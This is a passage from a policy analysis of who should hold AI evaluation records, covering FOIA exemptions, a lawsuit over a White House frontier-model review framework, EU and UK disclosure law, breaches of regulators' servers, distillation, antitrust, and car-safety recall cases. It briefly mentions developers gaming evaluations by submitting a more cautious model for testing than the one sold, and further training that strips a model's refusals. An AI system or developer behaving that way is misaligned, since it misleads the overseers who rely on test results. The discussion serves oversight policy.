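The 400 transcripts would easily fit that description, but the published 30% figure would not. In 2023, a federal appeals court ruled that the Federal Aviation Administration could use the same exemption to withhold Boeing's technical documents on the 737 MAX.

Even when an exemption applies, since 2016 the agency has been able to withhold a record only if it reasonably foresees that release would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law prohibits release. The company could explain how a rival would copy its prompts, but it would find it harder to describe any commercial damage, beyond some embarrassment, from revealing that the model refused 60 tasks.

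Even if the agency withholds the prompts, it must release any part of the file that it can reasonably separate from them, which probably includes the table of 400 outcomes. The journalist might get the table and 400 heavily redacted transcripts. She could then exclude the 100 refusals and crashes and calculate that the model succeeded in 40% of valid attempts, compared with the published 30% of all attempts. The redacted records would not show her how the model broke in.

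Under the Trade Secrets Act, a federal employee who discloses confidential business information without legal authority can face a fine and up to a year in prison, and must be dismissed. FOIA provides that authority for records that none of its exemptions cover. To release a record covered by Exemption 4, an official usually needs authority from another law.

The company can also sue to stop the release. In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that businesses can't sue directly under FOIA or the Trade Secrets Act, but can ask a court to review the agency's decision under general administrative law. If the agency refuses to release the table, the journalist can sue, and the agency must then justify its refusal. An official who wrongly withholds the table risks little more than a court order and the journalist's legal costs, so she will probably withhold it when in doubt.

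### Where the outcome is uncertain

It is unclear whether Exemption 4 covers the abandoned 45% run. The company kept it private, but the exemption also requires the information to be commercial. In a 2023 case about the suppliers of execution drugs, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that information doesn't become commercial merely because its release could hurt a business. The company might answer that the run shows how much computing time its product needs for a difficult job, which customers and rivals would like to know. That argument is reasonable, and a judge could accept or reject it.

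The harm test is uncertain too. Judges have disagreed since 2019 about how much commercial damage an agency must show. An agency could also argue that it needn't show any because the Trade Secrets Act already prohibits releasing anything Exemption 4 covers. If courts accept that, the 2016 reform will have almost no effect on records that companies submit.

Exemption 4 protects information obtained from someone outside the government, so it might not protect a score that federal testers produced themselves. It could still cover the parts of their report that repeat the company's secrets.

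Exemption 4 also does not deal directly with danger. A working attack on hospital software might have no commercial value and still be unsafe to release. The government could classify it and use Exemption 1, which covers information that officials have properly classified under the relevant executive order (U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, 2025). But classification would also stop most outside experts, and many of the company's own engineers, from discussing the file with officials.

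Congress could settle most of this before anyone files a record. Exemption 3 covers records that another statute specifically protects, and any such statute enacted since 2009 must cite the exemption. A law on AI test records could protect prompts, transcripts and attack methods while requiring the agency to release the outcome table, the test plan and the list of settings. It could also set when protection ends, such as after three years for prompts and on the day of repair for details of a software flaw. These limits should be in the law from the start, because *Monsanto* suggests that the government may have to pay compensation if it breaks an earlier promise of secrecy.

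### The White House withholds 60 pages

A lawsuit over the White House framework for reviewing frontier models gives an idea of how agencies use the exemptions, though the documents in dispute are policy records and correspondence, not test records.

In its *Complaint* (2026), the non-profit group Protect Democracy seeks the framework's text, the identity of its participants, their terms and the legal authority for the programme. The group sent requests to four federal bodies on 7 August 2026 and sued them on 1 September. It asked for speed because developers release new models every few weeks or months, so information about the reviews quickly goes out of date. It said it wasn't seeking the classified benchmarks used to decide which models the framework covers.

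The framework itself seemed easier to obtain. The executive order behind it classifies the benchmarks but not the framework, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). But an unnamed White House official told reporters on 3 August that the framework's unclassified status was no reason to broadcast it to everyone.

Protect Democracy (2026) asked the court to order complete searches by 15 September and the release of all non-exempt records by 30 September. It also asked for a Vaughn index, which describes each withheld record and justifies withholding it. Protect Democracy's earlier *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) had asked the agencies to estimate how much of each partly secret document they could not release.

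The first documents, totaling 132 pages, came quickly. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus received a copy and found nearly all of the useful content redacted. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) reported that the pages did show that two senior White House technology officials had taken part in the discussions. The group's lead counsel told Marcus that secret rules known only to a few powerful people were "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse".

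On 15 September, the two sides told the court that the group had narrowed its request to four categories of record. The Office of the National Cyber Director answered for all four defendants on 30 October, 84 days after the request. It had found 30 records totalling 60 pages and withheld every page. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the letter and index, which the group has posted online.

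| Records in the index | Pages | Date | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The framework | 7 | 31 July 2026 | 1 (national security), 3 (another statute), 5 (internal advice) |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May 2026 | 5 |
| 28 emails and letters telling AI companies which "trusted partners" could use a model early | 46 | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 1, 3, 4 (confidential business information) |

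The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the refusal came despite a September agreement between the two sides. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions the government claims.

Some of those claims look open to challenge. The office now says that releasing the framework could gravely damage national security, but in August an official treated it as unclassified. Officials may classify a document after someone requests it, but only if a senior official takes part in the decision. A judge could also question the need to withhold every sentence of seven pages of rules for a voluntary programme.

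The government's use of Exemption 4 is the closest parallel to what would happen with test records. The government wrote most of these 28 messages itself, but says the names of the trusted partners came from confidential customer lists that companies had given it. An agency could make the same argument to withhold an internal memo that quoted the invented company's prompts.

For Exemption 3, the office relies on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share information about cyber threats. According to Protect Democracy, the act's protections lapsed for about six weeks in the autumn of 2025 and were due to expire again on 30 September 2026 unless Congress extended them. A company deciding whether to hand over test records would want those records to stay protected even after the law expired.

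So far, the suit gives developers little reason to fear that federal officials will release their secrets too freely. The public has more reason to worry, because an agency that withholds its rules for reviewing models seems unlikely to publish the results voluntarily. But one case under one administration is weak evidence, and a court could still order the release of part of the 60 pages.

### How European and British law weigh the public interest

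In the EU, Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else applying the Act to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, including source code. They may request only the data they strictly need, must protect it with adequate cybersecurity, and must delete it once they no longer need it for its original purpose.

The deletion rule leaves less for a thief to find, but it weakens one of the main arguments for a government copy, that investigators could consult it years later. If the Commission deleted the invented file after a satisfactory review and someone used the model in an attack four years afterwards, investigators would depend on the company's version. The EU's code of practice partly makes up for this by having companies keep their test documentation for ten years.

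A separate regulation from 2001 gives people in the EU a right to request documents held by its institutions, including documents submitted by companies. The Commission must refuse if disclosure would undermine a company's commercial interests, unless an overriding public interest favours disclosure. It must normally consult the company when it isn't clear whether a document should be disclosed, and release any part that the exception doesn't cover.

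EU courts let the Commission presume that documents from a merger investigation are confidential without examining each one. But in *PTC Therapeutics v. European Medicines Agency* (2020), the Court of Justice upheld the release of most of a clinical study report because the company hadn't shown specifically how releasing the disputed passages would harm it. A developer would argue that its Model Report resembles a merger file because the developer gave it to officials to show compliance with the law. A journalist would argue that it resembles a clinical study report because both describe the safety of a product that people use. The AI Act doesn't settle which comparison is right.

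British law also weighs the public interest. The AI Security Institute is part of a government department, so people can request its records under the Freedom of Information Act 2000. Section 43 of that act lets officials withhold trade secrets and information whose release would be likely to harm someone's commercial interests, but only if the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure. Another exemption covers information that a company supplied in confidence, if the company could sue over its disclosure. Officials don't have to weigh the public interest separately under that exemption, but a court would consider it when deciding whether the company could sue.

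The three systems might therefore treat the abandoned 45% run differently. If an American judge found it commercial and confidential, the journalist could not overcome Exemption 4 by arguing that hospitals needed to know about it, but could make that argument in the EU or the UK. A British company would also have fewer ways to resist a release. The Information Commissioner hears complaints from requesters, but the act gives the company no right to appeal to the Commissioner, so it would have to go to court.

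### Stolen vaccine files and chemical plant plans

These laws do not prevent theft. In December 2020, the European Medicines Agency announced that it had suffered a cyberattack while it was reviewing the first Covid-19 vaccines. BioNTech and Pfizer said that intruders had accessed documents from their vaccine application on the agency's server, but that nobody had broken into the companies' own systems during the incident. Moderna later said that the attack had also exposed some of its documents.

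The following month, some of the stolen material appeared online, including internal emails about the vaccine reviews. The agency said the thieves had altered some of the correspondence in ways that could undermine trust in vaccines. The medical journal *The BMJ* studied leaked documents and reported that regulators had worried about the amount of intact mRNA, the vaccine's active ingredient, in some early commercial batches.

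The theft didn't stop the review. The agency recommended the BioNTech and Pfizer vaccine on 21 December, 12 days after announcing the attack, and drug companies still have to file their data with it. AI developers might also notice that the companies' own defences couldn't protect copies held on the agency's server. Altered documents are a particular danger for test records. If a thief changed the invented model's score from 30% to 90% and published the file, the company could use the digital fingerprint it had deposited to show that the leaked version was false.

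The second case involved the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, whose job is to protect others from hackers. It ran an online tool through which chemical plants reported their dangerous substances, weak points and security plans. In January 2024, an intruder got in through a flaw in a remote-access device made by Ivanti and used that access several times over two days. Only days earlier, the agency had ordered other federal bodies to protect themselves against flaws in the same product.

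The agency said it found no evidence that the intruder had taken any data. The files were encrypted, and the intruder's type of access didn't reveal the keys. But it couldn't rule out that someone had seen the plants' security plans and the personal details companies had submitted to have workers checked for terrorist ties. It took the tool offline, and in June it warned the companies and told users to change their password on any other account where they had used the same one.

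Congress had let the chemical security programme expire in July 2023, six months before the break-in. Plants no longer had to file anything, but their old filings were still on a system that an intruder could reach over the internet. A rule requiring the files to be deleted or moved offline when the programme ended would have reduced the exposure, even if the Ivanti device was still vulnerable.

### What a government store would need

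The White House framework has some rules for this kind of risk, at least for the models. The June order sets conditions on early access that cover confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), officials would keep the models in high-security environments and keep detailed logs of who accessed them. Test records need similar care, especially those that contain working attacks.

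The two break-ins suggest how an agency could protect these records. It could put the summary and outcome table on an ordinary secure system and keep full transcripts on machines with no internet connection. It could encrypt each developer's files with a different key, so one stolen key wouldn't open them all, and require two officials to approve any large copy. Another office should hold the access logs, because an intruder or dishonest employee who controlled both the records and the logs could hide what happened. The agency would also need a schedule for deleting records and a duty to warn developers within days of a suspected breach.

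These precautions cost money and make the file harder to use. Officials who have to travel to an offline machine will consult the file less often, and they won't be able to search it with an AI tool unless the agency installs one there. A small agency may do better to store only the fingerprints, the plan and the outcome table, and to read the transcripts at the company.

It is hard to tell from past breaches whether a government store of test records would be safer than a developer's own. Government agencies often have to disclose breaches, while companies can keep some thefts private, so a count of known breaches would tend to make governments look worse than they are. For example, *The New York Times* reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system early the previous year and taken details about its technology. OpenAI had told its staff but not the public.

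Even a complete count of thefts would take too long to be useful. If a new government store went five years without a theft, its yearly risk of theft could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or about 45%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out a yearly risk above 2% would take about 149 years of storage without a theft, such as 15 similar stores for ten years each. Both calculations also assume that no theft went unnoticed.

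Authorized attacks by security experts would give an answer sooner. The same team, with the same budget and time for each target, could try to steal dummy test files from the agency and from each developer, and record how far it got and how long each target took to notice. For part of the exercise, the team should have an ordinary employee's account, since a thief could be an insider at either a government or a company. If the agency did much worse than the developers, that would be a good reason to leave the transcripts with them until it improved. If it did better, developers could still point out that a second copy adds some risk, but they could no longer argue that their own servers were the safest place for the file.

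## What competitors could learn from test records

If someone stole the invented break-in file from a government server, the damage to the company would depend on which parts a competitor obtained and how soon. The competitor would have little use for much of the file, but a few parts could save it months of work.

### What each part is worth to a rival

| Part of the file | What a rival could do with it | Main sensitivity |
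|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Train a model to pass them, or to refuse only those tasks | Validity of the test; hazard if the weaknesses exist in real systems |
| Transcripts | Train its own model to imitate the answers and reasoning | Commercial; mostly hazard where they contain a working attack |
| Prompts, tools and settings | Get better work out of its own model | Mostly commercial |
| Scores before release | Guess how strong the next model is and when it will launch | Commercial |
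| Abandoned runs | Skip experiments that failed | Commercial |
| Details of safeguards | Copy them | Mostly hazard |

A rival that trained its model on the 40 simulated networks would make its own score on the test meaningless. The company that built the networks would have wasted its money, but it probably wouldn't lose customers. An outside evaluator who built them may want to hide them from the tested developer too. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that a developer running the model on its own servers can record the questions. They say this is partly why the makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions and held another set back. Giving the developer custody of the whole record would therefore expose an evaluator's tasks to a company with a reason to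 train on them.

Competitors could use the transcripts for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed large distillation campaigns by Chinese companies, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, has said that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable model while developing Kimi K3.

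The 400 transcripts would add little to a campaign of that size, and after launch a rival could pay for access to the model and generate its own. Before launch, however, the rival has no other way to get the model's outputs, and the transcripts may include written reasoning that the public product hides. A central store with 50 such tests from each of five developers would contain 100,000 transcripts.

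The prompts, tools and settings are probably the most valuable part of a test record to a competitor. If a particular combination raised a model's success rate from 20% to 30%, a rival could try it on its own model the same day, without retraining. Bucknall and colleagues say companies have a similar reason to hide their sampling procedures, the ways they use extra computing power while a model works on an answer. A regulator could often manage with less detail, such as the types of tool and the computing budget, unless it wanted to rerun the test.

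Some files also record the probabilities a model assigned to each possible next word. These help evaluators get a precise score from fewer attempts, but Charnock and colleagues warn that someone could use them to work out the model's size and parts of its design. A developer could leave the probabilities out of the copy it files with a government and still include every transcript. It could also identify the model version by an arbitrary number, as Bucknall and colleagues suggest, so that officials could check which version it tested without learning how that version was made.

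The 30% score is useful to a rival only before the company publishes it. A competitor that saw it in August might bring forward its own launch or cut its prices before the model came out in October. The abandoned runs could be useful for longer. If the engineers spent three days on each of 12 settings that failed, a rival could save up to 36 days by skipping them, though a setting that fails with one model may work with another.

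### Leaks without a break-in

An engineer who remembers a developer's best prompts can take them to a rival. Almost all agreements not to work for a competitor are unenforceable in California, where Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters, so she could change employers within days. Trade secret law still forbids her to take files or use her old employer's secrets, but the employer would find it hard to prove that she had remembered a prompt rather than thought of a similar one. Keeping the records with the developer doesn't prevent this, and the developer's engineers know much more than an official who reads transcripts for a week.

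Evaluators who work for several developers can also carry knowledge between them, perhaps without meaning to. Charnock and colleagues raise this risk and cite research on financial auditors. *Client Concerns About Information Spillovers from Sharing Audit Partners* (Kang, Lennox and Pandey, 2020) found that competing companies were less likely to share an audit partner (the accountant who leads an audit) when they thought a leak would harm them more.

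*Sharing Suppliers and Information Spillovers*, a UCLA dissertation, used mergers between large audit firms and the collapse of Arthur Andersen to study the same problem. It reports evidence consistent with auditors passing some information between clients, and found that rivals were more reluctant to share an auditor in concentrated industries. Frontier AI is also very concentrated, and few organisations can test its models. But the studies are better evidence that companies fear leaks than of how much money leaks cost them.

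Reuters reported that developers have discussed barring embedded evaluators from working at two companies at once. If such a ban applied to whole organisations, each developer would have fewer evaluators to choose from, and models would be harder to compare. A testing group could instead assign different people to each developer and make them wait several months before switching to another.

Uneven rules can also favor some competitors over others. Meta is outside the EU's code, for example, and smaller developers escape most of California's duties. If five companies all had to publish their outcome tables, each would see four tables in exchange for its own. A sixth company outside the rules could see all five without publishing anything.

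American pesticide law bars the EPA from knowingly giving a company's data to anyone who works for a business that sells pesticides abroad, unless the company consents. Anyone who wants to see the data must sign a statement first (FindLaw). A similar rule for AI records might deter a rival's employees, but it wouldn't deter a foreign intelligence service.

It is hard to establish how much commercial harm evaluators or governments have caused by leaking AI test records. Charnock and colleagues consider leaks by outside evaluators unlikely. But even if no cases were public, that would be weak evidence of safety, because a rival that copied a prompt wouldn't announce it, and the original developer might never find out or might prefer to keep quiet.

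### How quickly the secrets lose value

The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of more than 50 tests into an index of how capable AI models are. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Another 17 models took the lead between February 2024 and June 2026 and kept it for a median of about seven weeks.

A developer's lead is usually short, which suggests that it would lose less by publishing its test records later. Suppose, for illustration, that the commercial value of a pre-launch score halves every seven weeks. About 8% of it would remain after 26 weeks. In practice the value would probably fall faster, because the company usually publishes the main scores at launch.

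Methods may stay useful for much longer. If a way of combining prompts and tools lost half its value in a year, it would still have 71% of its value after the same 26 weeks. The company might also use the method on its next model, so an old file could reveal details of a new product. Epoch AI's figure does not measure how long such methods stay useful.

The index is an imperfect guide to commercial value in other ways. A model can keep earning money after it loses the lead. Epoch AI also counts every increase as a change of leader, even when the difference is within the margin of error, so a stricter count would lengthen several of the leads. A short lead also makes an early leak more damaging. If a company expects to stay ahead for seven weeks, a leak that saves its nearest rival three weeks could shorten that lead by over 40%.

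Other comparisons suggest a slower decline. In 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months (Epoch AI). Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months (Epoch AI). Competitors can therefore match much of what a leading model does within a year, though not necessarily with the same methods.

Distillation may already have shortened these gaps. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, testified that it had helped cut the American lead from 12 to 18 months to four to six months. The gaps therefore can't show how long a secret would last if nobody copied the models' outputs. A law that delayed publication should probably set a longer delay for methods than for scores, and let developers ask for more time for methods they still use.

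### Paying for a rival's tests

A rival could also save money by relying on another company's tests, without stealing anything. Pesticide makers have had this problem for decades. After one company has paid for the studies needed to register a chemical, a second company that wants to sell it could cite those results.

EPA's *Pesticide Registration Manual* describes two protections that US law gives the company that first registers a new active ingredient. Suppose the company submits its studies in 2028 and registers the ingredient in 2030. For ten years after registration, until 2040, another company can use the studies to support its own application only with the first company's permission. The second protection lasts 15 years from submission, so from 2040 to 2043 the other company can use the studies without permission but must offer to pay. After that, it can use them for free.

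If the two companies can't agree on a price, an arbitrator sets it. Courts can overturn the decision only for fraud, misrepresentation or other misconduct, and if the newcomer doesn't comply, the first company can ask the EPA to cancel the newcomer's registration. The price has been controversial. *Determining Compensation for Subsequent Use of Test Data Under FIFRA*, a law journal article, discusses whether arbitrators should base it on what the studies cost or on what they are worth to the newcomer. If the studies cost $10 million, an equal share would be $5 million, but a price based on value could be much higher if the studies let the newcomer earn an extra $30 million by reaching the market sooner.

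Since the 1978 change at issue in *Monsanto*, the EPA has been able to disclose most of this data, so a competitor can read a study that it may not yet use to register its own product. The EPA can enforce that restriction because the competitor has to apply to the agency to register the product. An AI company that copied a rival's prompts wouldn't have to tell any agency where it got them.

The pesticide rules also fit AI poorly because two companies can sell the same chemical, but their AI models differ. A regulator could learn almost nothing about a competitor's model from the invented 30% score, so the competitor would have little to gain by citing it. The main exception is a company that adapts someone else's open-weight model. It might reasonably cite the original developer's tests for dangerous abilities, as long as its changes hadn't added any such abilities. It couldn't rely on the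 developer's tests of safeguards, because further training can cheaply remove a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests.

Rivals are more likely to want the test itself. The 40 simulated networks may have taken months to build, and another developer could run its own model on them. Giving the builder ten years of exclusive use would be a bad rule, since it would force other developers to build their own tests or use worse ones. It makes more sense to compensate the builder. A government institute could buy the networks, test every developer's model on them while keeping the tasks secret from rivals, and charge each developer part of the cost. The builder would then recover some of its money.

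### Who benefits from secrecy

Secrecy can also protect established companies from competition. A newcomer that can't see which testing methods work has to repeat others' failures, while a large developer can afford its own experiments. Villasenor acknowledged this risk in his testimony.

Secrecy also makes it easier to exaggerate. Bucknall and colleagues point out that GPT-4's drawing of a unicorn in computer code is weaker evidence of creative reasoning if the model saw many similar drawings during training. They also warn that a company could submit a cautious version of its model for testing and sell a more useful but less cautious one. In both cases, information that the company calls commercially sensitive could show that its claim is misleading.

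These objections seem strongest for scores, version numbers and outcome tables, which customers need to compare products. They are weaker for prompts and tools. Publishing prompts and tools might help a small newcomer, but it would also help the newcomer's largest competitors, which have the computing power to use them immediately.

### What developers may tell each other

Developers could reduce duplicated work by sharing test results directly, but competition law limits what they can share. US antitrust law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrict competition. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, without considering their benefits, and judge most others case by case.

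Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* distinguishes warnings about technical threats from discussions of capabilities, release dates and the pace of development. If the invented company warned a rival about a new way around both companies' safeguards, the warning would resemble the cybersecurity sharing that federal agencies said in 2014 was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Revealing an unreleased model's score and launch date would be riskier, because the rival could use them to plan its own release. If the two companies agreed to wait until spring to launch any model that scored above 40%, a court might treat the agreement as an illegal limit on output, even if they cared only about safety.

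Many cases are less clear, and cautious company lawyers may stop researchers from sharing even lawful warnings. In December 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. They have been considering a replacement since February 2026, according to the Justice Department's *DOJ and FTC Extend Deadline for Public Comment* (2026).

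The International Center for Law & Economics, citing Bloomberg, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun sharing information to detect distillation but were unsure how much they could lawfully share. Meserole testified that antitrust concerns had kept members of his forum from even discussing how to counter distillation.

Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks and two House members introduced a bill in July 2026 that would give developers more protection when they share information about specified risks or agree to delay a release because of them. The risks include biological weapons, serious cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. A company would have to prove that it acted in good faith and solely to address these risks, and would have to notify the Justice Department before joining a coordinated delay.

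Just Security's article supports the bill, but its authors helped develop the proposal behind it. Gold (2026) reported an effort to pass the exemption as part of the annual defence bill in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*, an unnamed source told Bloomberg that the measure had already been added to the defence bill.

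Others doubt that developers need an antitrust exemption. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with such an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that large companies could use it to keep competitors out. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports similar worries among lawmakers and smaller technology companies. In March, Felstead (2026) argued in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that policymakers already had the tools to ease developers' fears. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, has said his company doesn't need a waiver for its current safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

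New guidance from the agencies would help with technical warnings, but it wouldn't bind private companies or states that wanted to sue. The bill would protect developers better, but it could also protect agreements that mainly benefit the largest developers. Limiting the bill to information sharing, and excluding coordinated delays, would reduce that risk.

Developers can avoid much of the problem by giving their records to a regulator or an outside evaluator instead of to each other. Antitrust law mainly restricts agreements between competitors, so it generally doesn't stop a company from filing its own test results with an agency. An official who found the same faulty grading program in two companies' files could warn every developer that used it without revealing anyone's scores, prompts or launch dates.

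## How car safety regulators use test records that manufacturers keep

An official needs to read developers' files to warn them about a faulty grading program, but she doesn't have to store the files herself. American car safety regulation has worked this way since a 1966 law. Manufacturers test their own cars and keep the results. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, checks some cars and demands records when it suspects a problem.

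### From the company's tests to a recall

Federal standards specify what a new car must do, such as how well it must protect dummies in a crash at a given speed. The manufacturer decides how to make sure that its car complies. It might crash a dozen cars or rely partly on computer simulations, because the law doesn't require it to run the exact tests in the standards. It then attaches a label certifying that the car complies and starts selling it, without sending NHTSA the results or waiting for permission.

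Under self-certification, a carmaker breaks the law if it certifies a car that it would have known didn't comply if it had taken reasonable care. It therefore has a good reason to keep its test records as evidence of that care.

NHTSA buys some new cars from dealers and pays laboratories to test them against the standards. If a car fails, the agency asks the manufacturer how it concluded that the car would pass. NHTSA can inspect a company's premises and records, and can order any person to file reports or answer specific questions. If it finds that a car has a safety defect or doesn't meet a standard, it can order a recall, though companies usually start one before the agency orders it.

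NHTSA usually reads a company's test records only after something else has made it suspicious. Under the same approach, an official checking the hypothetical break-in test would run the 40 tasks herself and demand the 400 transcripts only if her score differed from the published 30%.

### Ten years of records and a quarterly warning

Companies must keep some records whether or not NHTSA has asked for them. Under a rule NHTSA (2024) adopted, makers of vehicles, tyres and child seats must keep records for ten years, up from five, if they contain information about malfunctions that may affect safety. The rule therefore doesn't cover every test behind a car's certification. The change took effect on 15 October 2024.

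The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, had asked that manufacturers be required to keep records for at least 20 years, noting that 44% of the 43 defect inquiries then open involved vehicles or equipment that had gone into production more than ten years earlier. NHTSA replied that companies usually keep records for longer than they have to, and that it can prove a defect from a car's performance alone. The second reply is stronger, because a company that keeps extra records voluntarily can stop just when it has something to hide. But proving a defect from performance alone works only if investigators can still obtain and test the product.

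NHTSA also receives regular reports. Congress passed the TREAD Act in 2000 to give the agency earlier warning of defects, after Firestone tyres had failed on Ford Explorers in crashes that NHTSA linked to 271 deaths. The resulting rule, NHTSA's *Reporting of Information and Documents About Potential Defects* (2002), covers reporting and record-keeping. Larger manufacturers now file quarterly counts of consumer complaints, warranty claims, property damage claims and reports from dealers and their own staff, sorted by the part of the car involved. They also list claims that a defect killed or injured someone.

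These reports show how cars perform after sale, not in the company's tests. They can show that one model stalls much more often than others, but not what its engineers knew when they approved it. Companies do not have to keep the records behind the reports for more than five years.

### How a company asks for secrecy

A company that wants NHTSA to keep a document confidential must follow Part 512 of the agency's regulations, *Confidential Business Information* (eCFR, 2003). It must send the full document and a redacted copy, mark each passage it wants to protect, and explain what harm disclosure would cause and how long the protection should last. A company official must also certify, under penalty of perjury, that to the best of their knowledge the information has never become available outside the company.

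NHTSA's chief counsel decides whether a company's confidentiality claim is valid, and until then the agency releases only the redacted copy. The chief counsel should normally decide within 20 working days if someone has requested the document under FOIA, and otherwise within "a reasonable period of time". If the chief counsel rejects the claim, the company normally has 20 working days to ask for reconsideration before the information becomes public.

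Part 512 settles some common confidentiality claims in advance. It presumes that plans for a specific future model are confidential until that model goes on sale. It also protects the early-warning data on consumer complaints, warranty claims and reports from the field, so the public can't see much of what manufacturers report under the TREAD Act.

Even if a company has a valid claim to confidentiality, NHTSA must disclose information about a possible defect if its administrator decides that this will help the agency carry out its duties on defects and recalls. The administrator normally has to give the company 20 working days' notice and consider how to release the information with the least harm to the company, but can shorten the notice in an emergency.

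A manufacturer can claim that its entire response to a regulator is confidential, as Tesla did for the Cybercab, a robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals. On 10 September 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 21 requests about how it had certified the car, and Tesla had to answer under oath. The brake standard, for example, requires a driver to operate the brakes "by means of a foot control", which the Cybercab lacks. Tesla asked for eight more weeks and got until 30 October. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reported that Tesla's public answer was one sentence: "The entirety of this file is confidential business information."

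NHTSA can read the full answer and may still reject all or part of the claim. Under Part 512, general assertions may not be enough, and it seems unlikely that every line of 21 answers is a trade secret. But NHTSA has no fixed deadline to decide unless someone files a FOIA request, and people can ride in the car in the meantime. Bode (2026) quotes Ann Carlson, a former acting head of the agency, who thinks the investigation suggests that NHTSA is "super frustrated with Tesla". She contrasts the company with Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi business, which requested and received an exemption from the standards.

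### General Motors' ignition switch

The worst known failure of this system involved a cheap ignition switch. In some General Motors cars, including the Chevrolet Cobalt and Saturn Ion, a heavy key ring or a knock from the driver's knee could turn the switch out of the "run" position, which stopped the engine and kept the air bags from inflating in a crash.

According to the Justice Department's 2015 agreement with General Motors, a GM engineer approved an ignition switch in 2002 although it took less force to turn than GM's specification required. When the Chevrolet Cobalt went on sale with this switch, customers and journalists reported stalling. In 2006 the engineer approved a stronger switch but kept the old part number, so later investigators inside GM couldn't see why newer cars had fewer problems. By the spring of 2012, some GM staff knew that the original switch could disable the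 air bags. GM told the federal regulator, NHTSA, in February 2014, about 20 months later, although the law requires notice within five working days of finding a safety defect.

GM recalled about 2.6 million cars. In May 2014 NHTSA fined it $35 million, then the legal maximum and about 0.02% of GM's revenue the year before. Congress later tripled the maximum civil penalty to $105 million. In a 2015 agreement, GM gave up $900 million to settle criminal charges. It had acknowledged 15 deaths by then, but a compensation fund that it paid for eventually accepted claims over 124 deaths.

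NHTSA might not have acted sooner even if GM had been obliged to file its records, because the agency already had a good deal of evidence. In 2007, one of its officials proposed investigating why air bags weren't inflating in Cobalts and Ions, but a review panel turned him down. A 2015 report by the Transportation Department's inspector general found that GM had also sent NHTSA a Wisconsin state trooper's report on a fatal crash, which identified the ignition switch as a possible reason that the air bags hadn't inflated. Two agency employees reviewed the trooper's report and overlooked that explanation. The inspector general also found that a single employee did the first screening of the hundreds of complaints that the public sent every day.

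Officials would have learned something new from the 2002 test results and the 2006 approval. If these records had been in a government archive, an investigator who already suspected the switch could have confirmed the suspicion in an afternoon. Without that suspicion, officials would have had to notice a few pages among the records of every part in every American car. Filing the records earlier would therefore probably have shortened an investigation but might not have started one. Requiring manufacturers to report each change to a safety-related part, with the reason for it, would have been more likely to start one, because officials could have searched for such changes.

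An engineer working for the family of a woman who died in a Cobalt in 2010 eventually uncovered the redesign without GM's files. The engineer bought a replacement switch, took it apart, and found that it differed from the one in the woman's car, although both had the same part number.

### Cruise's missing 20 feet

On the night of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a GM subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It failed to detect that she was underneath, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. She survived with serious injuries.

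NHTSA's rules at the time gave Cruise one day to report the crash. The company filed on time but left the dragging out of both that report and its ten-day report. Its staff knew about the dragging by the morning after the crash. A law firm Cruise hired to investigate found that employees had tried to show officials the full video over a poor internet connection and had not described what it showed.

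California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. In September 2024 the company agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty. In November it admitted to the Justice Department that it had submitted a false report and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business the following month.

Automatically filing the original record would almost certainly have helped in this case. NHTSA had a report within a day, but Cruise wrote it and left out the dragging. If the rules had also required the video and the car's log, any official who watched the video to the end would have seen the dragging. A summary of the invented AI test could just as easily leave out the abandoned 45% run.

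The case involved much less material to review than GM's. One serious crash produces a few minutes of relevant video, while an agency could spend years reading a car company's engineering files. Officials can therefore reasonably demand the original records of serious events and ask only for summaries of routine testing.

### Crash reports with the explanation removed

Cruise filed its reports under an order that NHTSA first issued in 2021 for cars with automated driving or advanced driver assistance. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs for three years. It covers crashes in which the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact.

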